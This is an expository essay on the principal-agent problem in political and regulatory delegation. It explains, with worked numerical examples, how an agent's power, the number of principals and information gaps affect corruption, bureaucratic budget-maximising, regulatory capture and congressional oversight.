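# The principal-agent problem in delegated political and regulatory power: how the agent's power, the number of principals and the information gap affect abuse

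## How delegated power comes to be misused

The principal–agent problem arises whenever one party acts for another and has interests of its own. The principal is the person or body that delegates a task or power and bears the result, and the agent is whoever carries out the task or uses the power. Examples include clients and their lawyers, and shareholders and managers. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, also included "the state and the governed". Government is a hard case because its agents can tax, license and punish the people they serve. A common claim is that the scale of abuse depends on how much power the agent holds, how many principals it answers to, and how much it knows that they do not.

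Suppose a mayor has a million dollars of public money to rebuild a road. The residents are the principals, and they cannot see the accounts. The mayor can choose the contractor and materials without asking anyone, and this freedom is called discretion. The town pays for a gravel bed 20 centimetres deep, but the contractor lays only 15, and $100,000 of the saving goes to the mayor. That money is a rent, which is a gain from the position beyond what it took to get the mayor to accept the job. A lawful salary can also contain a rent. A mayor who would have served for $60,000 but earns $80,000 receives a rent of $20,000 without abusing the position. If the thinner road lasts seven years instead of ten, the residents lose about $300,000 worth of road, which is more than the mayor gains. Their agency loss is the difference between what they get and what a faithful, equally informed mayor would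 have given them.

*Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes how Olken measured theft from road projects in Indonesian villages. Engineers dug core samples from the new roads and surveyed local prices to estimate what each road should have cost. Olken also built short test roads, free of theft, to measure how much material is lost in ordinary construction. On average, about 24 percent of the reported cost was missing. Most of the theft came from inflated quantities, such as a bill for 1,000 cubic metres of rock when only 800 had arrived. Villagers were much worse at spotting this than at spotting an inflated price for cement. When missing spending rose by 10 percent, the probability that a villager reported any corruption rose by only 0.8 percent.

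Closing such a gap costs money. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, identify three "agency costs": what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, and the "residual loss" that remains after both. The agency loss in the road example is roughly this residual loss. A town that pays inspectors $400,000 to save $300,000 worth of road is $100,000 worse off, so even well-run principals will accept some loss.

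### Hidden acts, hidden facts and honest failure

The mayor can know more than the residents in two ways, one of which concerns what the mayor did. In Ross's model the result, w(a, θ), depends on the agent's act a and on a state of the world θ that the agent does not control, and the principal can base the agent's pay only on the result. A road may crumble after three winters because the mayor had too little gravel laid or because it rained too much. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Ross observes that the theory would lose most of its interest if the principal could tie pay directly to the act.

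The other, hidden information, concerns facts that existed before the mayor acted, such as whether the old road needed replacing or whether this candidate was honest. It can lead to adverse selection. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* gives a political example, in which people with extreme views seek out jobs in the bureaucracy and the courts. The distinction matters for remedies because a camera in the mayor's office would reveal a hidden act but would do little for residents who watch the mayor sign the order and cannot tell whether the road needed the work.

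Abuse is the use of delegated power for the agent's own benefit or a third party's, at the principals' expense. Not every agency loss is abuse, since a mayor may overpay a contractor because she is bad at bargaining. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) studied Italian public bodies that bought standardized goods and found that some paid systematically more than others for equivalent items. They call waste "active" when the decision maker benefits from it, as with bribery, and "passive" when nobody in charge does, as with red tape. Both raise the price, and an outsider who sees only the price cannot tell them apart, which is much of the reason abuse is difficult to measure.

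An agent can also fail because they don't know what the principals want. The political scientist Barry Mitnick recalls that Ross called this the "ice cream cone problem", in which someone buying a cone for a friend has to pick a flavour without knowing the friend's taste. Sometimes the principals disagree among themselves. If the mayor openly builds a cycle lane that half the town opposed, the losing half has a grievance about policy, and its remedy is to win the next argument or vote.

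Abuse is not always easy to distinguish from error or disagreement. CORE Econ's *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents* describes governments that cut taxes or raise spending just before an election, so that incomes are rising when people vote and the inflation comes afterwards. No money is stolen and no law is broken. Yet if ministers know the boom will end badly and arrange it to keep their jobs, they are using public power for private benefit, and it is fair to call that abuse. If they sincerely believe the economy needs the stimulus, it is an error or a disagreement, although the budget figures would look the same.

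### The chain of delegation

The general theory of agency dates from the 1970s. According to Mitnick (2006), in *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, he and Ross proposed it independently in 1973 at the University of Pennsylvania, where Ross taught economics and Mitnick was a doctoral student in political science. Mitnick has a stake in this account, but he quotes a 2005 review by the sociologist Susan Shapiro that supports it. Ross asked which fee schedule leads the agent to choose what the principal wants. Mitnick studied the institutions that grow up around imperfect control, and his early applications included regulators. At Mitnick's thesis defence in 1974, the political scientist Edward Banfield asked whether the theory might explain corruption, and the next year Banfield published a paper using it to do so. Jensen and Meckling then produced the best-known application, to company managers,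 and noted that the same problem exists in "governmental authorities and bureaus". Political scientists widely adopted the theory only after Moe (1984), in *The New Economics of Organization*, applied it to public bureaucracy.

Power in government is delegated in several steps, not just one as between a client and a lawyer. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, compare 17 West European countries across four steps: voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its individual ministers, and ministers to civil servants. A minister is therefore both parliament's agent and the ministry's principal. Regulation adds a further step, from the official to the firm. The firm is an agent only in a loose sense, since nobody has given it public power, but the inspector depends on it to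 carry out the rules and knows less about its plant than it does.

Losses compound along such a chain. If each of four stages delivers 90 percent of what the stage above intended, voters get about 66 percent of what they intended (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), although no single agent has strayed far. The people who are supposed to check on agents are agents too. Olken and Patrick Barron studied weigh stations in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where officers were supposed to ticket any truck more than 5 percent over the legal weight. Olken and Pande report that 42 percent of trucks were more than 50 percent over, and almost all the drivers paid a bribe and drove on. The damage a truck does to a road rises with the fourth power of its weight, so a truck 50 percent over the limit does about five times as much damage as one at the limit. The public pays for the repairs, and the bribe bears no relation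 to their cost.

Agents can also help choose the principals who oversee them. Moe (2006), in *Political Control and the Power of the Agent*, found that American public school teachers and their unions were active and influential in electing the authorities that govern them. Regulated firms can gain similar influence over a regulator through donations, lobbying or the promise of later jobs. A regulator that ends up serving the industry instead of the public or the legislature is usually described as captured.

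### When abuse pays

Whether the mayor takes the $100,000 depends partly on character and partly on arithmetic. The arithmetic comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. He wrote that expected utility as

EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y)

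where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment and p the probability of conviction. For an agent who cares only about the average outcome, and who otherwise gains nothing, this reduces to a short condition. Write G for the gain, F for the loss if punished, and p for the chance that someone catches the agent and imposes that loss. Abuse pays when

G > pF

Suppose the mayor can steal $100,000 (G) and the punishment (F), which might combine a fine, a lost career and a prison term, is equivalent to losing $400,000. If the chance of punishment (p) is 20 percent, the expected loss is $80,000 and the theft pays, but at 30 percent the expected loss is $120,000 and it does not. The break-even point is G/F, or 25 percent. If the money within the mayor's reach doubles to $200,000, the break-even point rises to 50 percent, so inspections that were just good enough must become twice as likely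 to lead to punishment. Once G passes $400,000, even certain punishment will not deter theft, and the principals must either put less money within reach or find a heavier penalty.

These figures assume that the mayor keeps the money even after punishment. In the version that Olken, in *Corruption Lecture 2*, takes from Becker and George Stigler, an official who earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere loses both the job and the bribe b on detection. The official is then indifferent between honesty and corruption when

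w − v = b (1 − p) / p

With w − v at $400,000 and b at $100,000, the break-even p falls from 25 to 20 percent, and doubling the bribe raises it to 33 percent instead of 50. The exact threshold therefore depends on whether an official who is caught keeps the bribe, but in both versions a bigger bribe calls for better detection. The second version also shows how rents can be useful, since the gap between w and v is itself a rent, and the fear of losing it keeps the official honest. CORE Econ makes the same point about elected leaders, whose salary and prestige give them something to lose at the next election.

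Olken and Pande account for character by subtracting from the bribe a "dishonesty cost" d, which varies from person to person. If enforcement is good enough to deter everyone, d has no effect on who wants the job. Otherwise, people with a low d gain more from office than honest people do and have more reason to seek it. Years of weak enforcement may therefore fill a town hall with people whom a given rate of inspection deters less.

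Giving the agent more power raises G, and a wider information gap lowers p. The number of principals may change both p and F, since it can affect how closely anyone watches the agent and how readily anyone punishes abuse.

In practice, an official's power can also change p and F. A powerful mayor may appoint the auditor, which lowers p, or may have a more pleasant office to lose, which raises F. Punishment also requires somebody to look, find proof and then act on it, so p is the product of three probabilities. If each step happens half the time, p is 12.5 percent, well short of the 25 percent that the example requires. Better information, which Brazil sought by auditing its mayors, makes the first two steps more likely, but the third still depends on voters, prosecutors and judges.

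### What "the number of principals" can mean

People who say that abuse grows or shrinks with "the number of principals" may mean any of four quantities, which may not all move p and F in the same direction.

The first is the size of a collective principal, a group that instructs its agent as one body, as an electorate does. When a town grows from a thousand voters to a million, the mayor still faces one election, but each voter has less reason to study the accounts and can leave that to the others. The agent may also listen to only some of the group's members. CORE Econ recounts an experiment in which an interest group asked 191 members of the US Congress for meetings on behalf of local constituents, all of whom had given to the member's campaign. Only 2.4 percent got to see the member or the chief of staff when the request described them just as residents, compared with 12.5 percent when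 it also identified them as donors.

The number of principals who can independently instruct, reward or punish the same agent is a separate factor. A mayor, for example, may answer to a council, a finance ministry and a court of audit. A second overseer might catch what the first one missed. But each might also assume that another is watching, and the mayor might play them off against each other. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

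The number of people exposed to the agent affects abuse mainly through G. One dollar from each of 100,000 residents makes $100,000, and no single victim has much reason to complain. Truckers in Aceh made small payments of this kind. On just over 300 trips, Olken and Barron's observers, dressed as drivers' assistants, counted more than 6,000 illegal payments, most worth between 50 cents and a dollar. The payments came to 13 percent of the marginal cost of a trip, more than the driver's pay. The people exposed need not be principals. A trucker passing through from another province pays at a corrupt checkpoint but has no vote on who runs it.

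Finally, dividing power among several agents can raise or lower the total bribe, depending on whether a citizen needs approval from all of them or any one of them. Olken and Pande set out a result from Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny about officials who sell permits. Suppose that 100 firms want a permit and that each extra dollar of bribe drives one of them away. A single official earns the most by charging $50, which leaves 50 firms and brings in $2,500. If each firm instead needs two permits from two officials who set their bribes separately, each official ends up charging about $33. The total bribe rises to about $67, only 33 firms go ahead, and the officials collect about $2,200 between them. This happens because neither official takes account of the business that the other loses. If either official can issue the one permit a firm needs, they undercut each other and the bribe falls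 below $50.

After President Soeharto fell in 1998, many observers thought Indonesia had shifted to the costlier, uncoordinated form of bribery, because officials at every level seemed to be demanding bribes independently. Indonesia's score on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, where 10 is very clean, fell from 2.0 to 1.7 within a year. But the press had also become free to report corruption, and Olken and Pande point out that perceptions could have worsened while actual corruption fell.

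## The view that better-informed agents take what they can

In the 1960s and 1970s a group of mostly American economists began to assume that officials and politicians, like shoppers and firms, pursue their own interests within the limits they face. Their work, known as public choice, supplies the strongest case for expecting agents to exploit delegated power. The case holds even if officials are no worse than anyone else. An agent who knows what a task costs can ask for more money than the task needs, and principals who don't know the cost have trouble refusing. In the extreme case, the agent can keep asking for more until the principals would rather go without.

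### A bureau that alone knows its costs

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of a government bureau seeks the largest budget available. Salary, perks, reputation and patronage tend to grow with the budget. The capacity to do good does too, so he thought the assumption roughly right even for public-spirited officials. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a single budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject, rather than selling its output by the unit.

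Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, write the model in a form that is easy to put numbers to. Suppose a coast guard runs Q patrols a year, and the most the legislature would pay for them, in thousands of dollars, is

B = 100Q − Q²

Each patrol costs 60, so Q patrols cost 60Q, and only the coast guard knows this. The twentieth patrol adds 61 to the programme's value and the twenty-first adds 59, so a legislature that knew this cost would stop at 20. Those 20 patrols are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves a surplus of 400.

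The coast guard instead offers 40 patrols for 2,400, which is exactly what they are worth to the legislature, so it is just willing to accept. The second 20 patrols cost 1,200 but add only 800 in value, and this loss of 400 cancels the surplus on the first 20. A legislature that knew the cost would offer 1,200 for 20 patrols instead. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that the bureau prevents this by exaggerating what any smaller programme would cost.

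All the money pays for real patrols, 40 of them at the lowest possible cost, so nothing has been stolen, and Niskanen points out that a cost-effectiveness study would find no waste. Visible waste appears only when the service is cheap to provide. If a patrol cost 40, the coast guard would offer 50 patrols for 2,500, because the legislature would pay nothing extra for a fifty-first. Those patrols would cost 2,000 to provide, and the other 500 could go on unnecessary staff. Whether either case counts as abuse depends on the official's motives, as with a pre-election boom.

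The bureau's suppliers gain too. In Niskanen's worked example, where costs rise with output, a bureau produces two-thirds more than a competitive industry would. The public's surplus falls from 5,000 to nothing, while the suppliers' surplus rises from 1,250 to about 3,470. He therefore expected suppliers to join the bureau in promoting its services.

Miller and Moe mainly object that Niskanen's legislature behaves very strangely. It tells the bureau the most it would pay and then lets the bureau choose, although legislatures write the budget. Miller and Moe suppose instead that a legislative committee asks for a price per unit and then decides how much to buy. If the committee conceals how much it values the service and makes the bureau quote first, the bureau does best by quoting its true cost. In the coast guard example, the bureau quotes 60, the committee buys 20 patrols, and the public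 keeps the full surplus of 400.

With these numbers, the committee does just as well if it reveals its demand. At a price of p it will buy (100 − p)/2 patrols, so a price of 50 would give the coast guard its largest budget, but that would not cover its costs and it has to quote 60. The damage in Niskanen's version therefore comes from the combination of secret costs and an all-or-nothing offer. Secrecy alone does harm when patrols are cheap. If the true cost is 40 and the committee has revealed its demand, the coast guard quotes 50 and has 250 left over after costs, but it sells 25 patrols instead of the efficient 30, so government is too small.

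Handing the job to a private monopoly would not help in the original example, because a contractor who knew the committee's demand would sell only 10 patrols at 80 each and make a profit of 200.

Niskanen's partial answer was that legislators who want more of a service tend to join the committee that oversees it, and that the committee can present the full legislature with a single yes-or-no vote. Miller and Moe reply that this puts the blame on the committee system, and that research on Congress had generally found its appropriations committees to be frugal. They also admit that their own best case is unrealistic, because a coast guard that has bargained with the same committee for ten years will have a fair idea of what the committee will pay. But legislators can also learn about costs from outside the bureau, for instance through complaints and procedural rules.

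Another objection concerns motives. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that self-interested senior officials often have little reason to pursue a large budget. They do the work of winning it, but most of the money goes to others, such as contractors or benefit claimants. They would rather work in a small, elite office close to ministers, with interesting problems and few staff to manage. Dunleavy called this "bureau-shaping", and it helps explain why senior officials might welcome contracting out or the transfer of routine work to separate agencies, as happened under Britain's Next Steps reforms. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009), Gailmard adds that officials care about their reputations and want to avoid public embarrassment, which gives legislators a way to influence them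 that doesn't depend on budgets.

A different motive does not necessarily reduce the legislature's loss. Suppose the coast guard's chiefs want spare money for pleasant offices and easy workloads instead of a large budget. If they can still make an all-or-nothing offer, they will propose 20 patrols for 1,600, spend 1,200 on patrols and keep 400. The number of patrols is now right, but the legislature is as badly off as it was with 40. The loss from Dunleavy's officials is harder to estimate, because interesting work is hard to price and what they want may sometimes benefit the public.

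### A government that taxes all it can

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan extended the argument from a bureau to a whole government in *The Power to Tax* (1980). Their model is perhaps the simplest version of the claim that more power means more abuse. The government raises as much revenue as its taxing powers allow and spends on the public only what it must. Suppose taxable activity would be worth $100 million without any tax, and shrinks by $1 million for each percentage point of tax. Suppose also that a 10 percent rate, which raises $9 million, pays for the services people want. The government instead sets a rate of 50 percent, which raises the maximum of $25 million and leaves $16 million for officials and their friends. If the tax base doubles, so does the most the government can take.

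This view also led Brennan and Buchanan to favour constitutional limits on what governments may tax, because they worried that a broad base gives a greedy government more to take. Economists generally recommend taxing a broad base at a low rate, which distorts people's choices the least. In the example, a constitution that exposed only 36 percent of the activity to tax would hold revenue to $9 million even at the 50 percent rate. But a well-meaning government would face the same ceiling in a war or an epidemic.

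Brennan and Buchanan intended the model mainly as a worst case to guard against when writing a constitution. It describes actual democracies poorly because it assumes that elections barely constrain the government. A government that taxed at 50 percent when 10 percent would be enough would be easy for its opponents to campaign against. Even a ruler who faces no election may take less than he could. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a self-serving ruler who expects to stay for decades has reason to provide roads and courts, since a richer country yields more tax.

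### Klitgaard's formula

The economist Robert Klitgaard compressed much of this reasoning into a formula, which he repeated in an article for the IMF (1998):

C = M + D − A

In Klitgaard's formula, corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. Corruption should be worse where people can't get a service elsewhere, where the official decides who gets it, and where nobody checks the result. Klitgaard thought this held in companies and charities as well as in government. *A Primer for the London Anti-Corruption Summit* (2017) gives a remedy for each term: encourage competition, limit and clarify what officials may decide, and hold them accountable for their decisions.

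Nobody can calculate anything with the formula because its terms have no units, and scoring each one out of ten does not solve the problem. A clerk might be the only person issuing fishing licences but have to give one on the spot to anybody with $20. This clerk has a monopoly but no discretion, and so has almost no favours to sell. With equal accountability, the formula would give the clerk the same score (10 + 0) as an official with moderate monopoly and discretion (5 + 5), who could do much more harm. Multiplying monopoly by discretion might be more accurate.

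The terms also affect one another, since wide discretion reduces accountability by making it harder to prove that a decision was corrupt. None of the terms measures how much the agent could gain, so a parking attendant and a defence minister could get the same score.

Klitgaard called the formula "a quick summary" in *Remarks By Robert Klitgaard at the Carter Center Conference*, and *A principal-agent model of corruption* (Groenendijk, 1997) describes the model behind it as "largely heuristic". The formula works as a checklist. A reviewer of a licensing office can ask whether applicants could go elsewhere, what the staff decide for themselves and who would notice a bad decision, and will probably find the weak points without calculating anything.

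The formula also leaves out the person offering the bribe. Groenendijk treats the briber as a second principal, who pays the agent to act for them instead. In regulation, this second principal is often the industry the agent is supposed to control.

### How industries win over regulators

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. For example, he said the American quota on imported oil raised the cost of petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year. That is about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little to justify anyone's studying oil policy. By Stigler's figures, the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. It preferred the quota because newcomers to oil refining would have claimed a share of any cash subsidy. Control over entry keeps the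 gain among existing firms, and Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

A political party needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both. A politician who turns down ten industries makes ten well-funded opponents and doesn't gain enough public support to offset them. Voters choose between candidates rather than policies, and few will notice that a politician has saved them $25. A small group with a lot at stake can therefore prevail over a much larger one that loses more in total.

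Stigler offered only limited evidence for his thesis. He compared the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where longer rail hauls meant that trucks competed less with trains. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the line between them.

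Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out a more innocent explanation for the general pattern. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks are less dangerous there. Stigler's other test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave results that he called "not robust". He also suggested that more concentrated industries can invest more in lobbying, but only as a plausible conjecture.

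Industries have also fought much of the regulation they supposedly acquire. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration, wrote in ProMarket (2021) that established drug companies "fought these laws tooth and nail" when Congress tightened drug approval in 1938 and 1962, although they stood to benefit most. Industry likewise opposed the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s.

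Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, offers a more modest version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he says that an industry often resists the creation of an agency but usually plays a prominent part in its later operation. This version fits the history better and suggests that the danger of capture grows after voters and journalists lose interest.

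A regulation that benefits existing firms may not be evidence of capture, although Stigler thought that researchers should infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter notes that a regulator has more data on older firms and can therefore be more confident about their products. It may approve those products sooner even if it is honest and the industry has no influence over it. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this explanation fitted the FDA's behaviour far better than Stigler's did. An accusation of capture therefore needs evidence that the industry's influence changed a decision and that the public would otherwise have been better off. This is hard to establish where regulators must rely on industry expertise anyway, as in aircraft certification.

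### What a regulator can hide

Stigler made little distinction between legislators and regulators. In practice a legislature sets up a regulator because it lacks the time and expertise to study an industry itself, and the regulator can then choose what to pass on. Tirole (1990), in *L'économie politique de la réglementation*, explains this with a simplified version of the model in Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991). The firm knows its own technology. The regulator sometimes discovers it and can prove it, and so can either report the truth or pretend to have found nothing. The legislature sees only the firm's final cost,

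C = β − e

where β is what the work would cost without any effort to economise and e is the amount that the managers save.

An invented example shows what the regulator's silence is worth to a power company. The company has either an old plant, where β, the cost before any savings, is $140 million a year, or a modern one, where β is $120 million. Saving e million dollars puts the managers to trouble they value at e²/80 million dollars. The efficient saving is $40 million, because at that point saving one more dollar would take about a dollar's worth of trouble. To get this saving from an old plant, the legislature must cover the final cost of $100 million and pay the managers another $20 million for their trouble. A company with a modern plant can take the same deal and reach $100 million by saving only $20 million. Its managers' trouble is then worth $5 million, so it keeps the other $15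 million of the payment. Economists call this $15 million an information rent, because the company earns it only while the legislature doesn't know which plant the company has.

If the regulator can prove that the plant is modern, the company stands to lose $15 million, so it will never pay more than that for silence. The regulator will receive less, because the company can rarely hand over cash. It has to use dinners, friendly relations or a future job, which are worth less to the regulator than they cost the company. If each dollar of benefit to the regulator costs the company $1.50, the bribe can be worth at most $10 million to the regulator. A company with an old plant has no reason to bribe anyone, because it has no rent to protect.

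The legislature can respond by outbidding the company, which means giving the regulator $10 million whenever it proves that a plant is modern. (It could also threaten an equivalent punishment, if it had a good chance of catching a regulator who stayed silent.) Or it can shrink the rent by demanding smaller savings from an old plant:

| Savings required of an old plant | Total cost of an old plant, including managers' trouble | Rent of a modern plant | Most a bribe can be worth to the regulator |
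|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 15 | 10 |
| 30 | 121.25 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 125 | 5 | 3.3 |

*All figures in millions of dollars a year.*

Cutting the target from 40 to 30 wastes $1.25 million a year if the plant is old, but it lowers the largest possible bribe by a third. Tirole's legislature would set a target somewhat below 40 even with an honest regulator, to avoid overpaying modern plants, and the threat of bribery leads it to lower the target further. The possibility of corruption therefore makes firms less efficient, at the public's expense, even if no bribe is ever paid. An outside observer who saw no collusion might wrongly conclude that it was not a problem. The company also loses, because the legislature expects it to offer bribes and leaves it a smaller rent.

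Tirole finds that if few regulators are corruptible, paying all of them for their reports costs more than tolerating an occasional bribe, so legislatures should not always try to prevent every bribe. His advice on incentives can also reverse if the regulator's job is to audit the firm's accounts instead of studying its technology. A contract that reimburses costs then gives the firm a reason to pad its bills and bribe the auditor to overlook it. A fixed price removes that reason because the firm's payment doesn't depend on the costs it reports.

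The model also changes Stigler's account of who has influence, in which a group's power depends on its stake and how easily it can organise. Tirole adds that the group must gain from keeping the legislature ignorant. Taxpayers who also use the electricity want the legislature to know the plant's true cost, so they have no reason to corrupt the regulator, however well organised they are. Neighbours who object to the plant's smoke might have a reason to. If the legislature would approve an old plant only when it was sure of the costs, the neighbours would gain if the regulator hid what it knew.

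Tirole applies the same logic to public purchasing. An agency that can weigh quality against price may get the public a better aircraft, but it can also adjust the weights until a favoured bidder wins. Requiring the agency to accept the lowest bid removes that opportunity, at the risk of buying a worse aircraft. Splitting the regulator's work between two agencies may also help prevent collusion.

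All this assumes the legislature wants what is best for the public. Tirole accepts that politicians are also open to influence, through campaign contributions or contracts for their law firms, and in that case a legislature may not want to hear the truth about the plant. In other work, he and Laffont consider politicians and officials who can collude with an industry to set high prices but must by law consult the public on their plans first. If consumers or journalists then find proof that the prices are unjustified, a court can punish those responsible.

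## The view that principals keep control by design

In the 1980s a group of American political scientists and economists argued, against Niskanen, that the legislature moves first, because it creates an agency, sets its budget and writes its procedures before the agency does anything. In Niskanen's model the bureau moves first, and the legislature can only accept or reject its offer. A legislature that designs an agency well has little need to watch it afterwards, so it may be getting what it wants even when it looks negligent.

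### When obedience looks like neglect

Weingast and Moran (1982) argued in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* that perfect congressional control of American regulators would look much like what critics had long complained about: few hearings, appointments and budgets approved with little scrutiny, and little knowledge of the agencies' work. Congressional subcommittees can reward helpful agencies with money, influence who runs them, and keep public hearings in reserve as a punishment. Agencies that expect to be punished for defying Congress will avoid doing so, which makes hearings rarely necessary.

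Under the earlier rule that an agent gains from abuse when G > pF, Congress punishes nobody in two opposite cases: when the expected punishment is high enough that nobody misbehaves, and when the chance of punishment is zero and everybody misbehaves. Researchers therefore can't distinguish an obedient agency from an unwatched one by counting hearings.

A better test is whether an agency's decisions change when its overseers' preferences do. Weingast and Moran applied this test to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices. Many people in the late 1970s thought the FTC was out of control. Weingast and Moran measured senators' preferences by their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The ratings alone correctly predicted 82 percent of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the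 FTC was more liberal by this measure, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses.

After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped several of the FTC's projects, including a proposed rule on advertising to children. Weingast and Moran point out that as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing the commission for moving too slowly. On their account, the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted and was unprepared when a new one took over.

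This is persuasive about where the FTC's policies came from, but less so about how tightly Congress controlled the commission. The statistics end in 1976, so they don't show the commission adjusting to its new overseers. Presidents appoint the commissioners, and consumer protection was popular in those years, so the subcommittee and the commission may have moved together without either directing the other. The theory may also be impossible to disprove if quiet years count as evidence of control and public fights count as temporary lapses in it.

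Even if Weingast and Moran are right, the public may not be well served, because an agency can fully obey a few legislators who use it to benefit their own supporters. Weingast and Moran found that the FTC answered to a subcommittee whose views differed from those of the Senate as a whole, and they concluded that tying agencies more closely to such committees could make matters worse.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

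To keep control, the legislature still has to find out about misconduct. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways to do this. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble themselves, for example by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. With a "fire alarm", they wait for the people affected to complain.

McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, explains why politicians tend to prefer alarms. A patrol takes a lot of time and may uncover problems that no voter cares about. A complaint comes from someone who cares and may be grateful to the politician who fixes the problem. A legislature that holds few routine inquiries may therefore still be well informed.

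Alarms work only if the victims know that something is wrong, and the Indonesian villagers Olken studied were poor at noticing missing rock. Alarms also favour people with a lot at stake, for the same reason that Stigler expected a small industry to prevail over a large public.

A complaint may also be false. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, asked what a legislator can learn from one. In their model, an agency has proposed a new policy, and an informed outsider tells the legislator whether it is better or worse than the existing one. The legislator can pay to investigate, and then accepts or rejects the proposal. Four conditions help the legislator learn:

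- **A penalty for lying.** If a false statement costs the outsider t when exposed, and exposure has probability v, the expected penalty is t × v. Suppose a trucking association would lose access worth $1 million if caught lying about a safety rule, and the chance of that is 20 percent. It won't lie to save less than $200,000. Legislators who hear its complaint know that either the complaint is true or the association has more than $200,000 at stake.
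- **A costly action.** An agency that spends two years writing a rule presumably wants a substantial change. This tells legislators something about the size of the change, but not whether they will like it.
- **Similar preferences.** A legislator can believe an outsider who wants the same things, since neither gains by misleading the other. The danger is in misjudging what the outsider wants.
- **A chance of verification.** A railroad that competes with the truckers has every reason to expose their exaggerations. Congress also has its own auditor, created in 1921 and then called the General Accounting Office.

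No single condition is essential, but if all four are missing, the legislator learns nothing from the complaint. If investigating also takes too many resources, Lupia and McCubbins conclude that delegation amounts to abdication. The legislature may keep all its formal powers to reward and punish, but it doesn't know when to use them.

Truthful complaints can also mislead. A heart drug might save 500 patients a year and kill 50. If the regulator approves it, the families of the 50 know whom to blame. If the regulator refuses, the 500 deaths look like ordinary heart deaths, and hardly anybody complains. A legislature that relies on complaints will push even an honest regulator towards refusing. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) analyse this kind of imbalance in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* and find that lopsided information from outside makes political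 control lopsided too.

*Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* adds that decisions become inconsistent as well as biased when the signals are too crude for the problem. A plane crash that kills 100 people sets off far more alarms than 100 separate fatal car accidents, so a regulator that responds to alarms may spend much more to save a life in the air than on the road. The agency loss in these examples comes from how the principals monitor, not from anyone abusing power.

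### Stopping a decision before it is made

Even if the alarm works, the legislature may learn the truth too late to do anything. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) explain why in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, using a model of a law that needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president.

In a simplified version, the House, the Senate and the president set the percentage by which factories must cut their pollution. The House wants 20, the Senate 50 and the president 80, and they agree on 50. The environmental agency then announces 70. The House and Senate object, but the president prefers 70 to 50 and vetoes any bill to restore 50. Assuming Congress cannot override a veto, the agency can choose any number between 20 and 80 without being overruled, because any change would make at least one of the three worse off.

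If the agency overreaches and announces 95, all three want something lower. But the president's ideal is 80, so 65 and 95 are equally far from it, and he will veto anything below 65. The new law will therefore be at least 15 points above the original deal of 50, even though everyone saw what the agency did and nobody changed their mind. For this reason, McCubbins and colleagues argue that legislators need to constrain agencies in advance and cannot rely on correcting them later.

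One way to keep control of an agency is to make it reveal its plans early. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American agencies generally have to announce that they are considering a rule, invite comments, respond to the evidence and explain their decision. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the delay people often complain about is partly deliberate, because it gives legislators and their supporters time to object while the old policy is still in force. The procedure also gives the people affected the information they need to raise an alarm.

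Procedures can also favour one side, which these writers call "stacking the deck". A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, whereas for many other chemicals the regulator has had to show that the product is dangerous. The second arrangement favours manufacturers without an explicit rule that they should win. McCubbins gives the example of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which originally had to invite outsiders to write its safety rules but couldn't afford to pay them, so only groups willing to cover the cost themselves could take part.

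If an agency's procedures are well designed to favour certain groups, the agency should keep following those groups as their wishes change, without new instructions from Congress. McCubbins and colleagues call this "autopilot". They treat procedure as a way for Congress to control the agency, but it could just as easily help an industry capture the agency, if the legislators who wrote the procedures were working for that industry.

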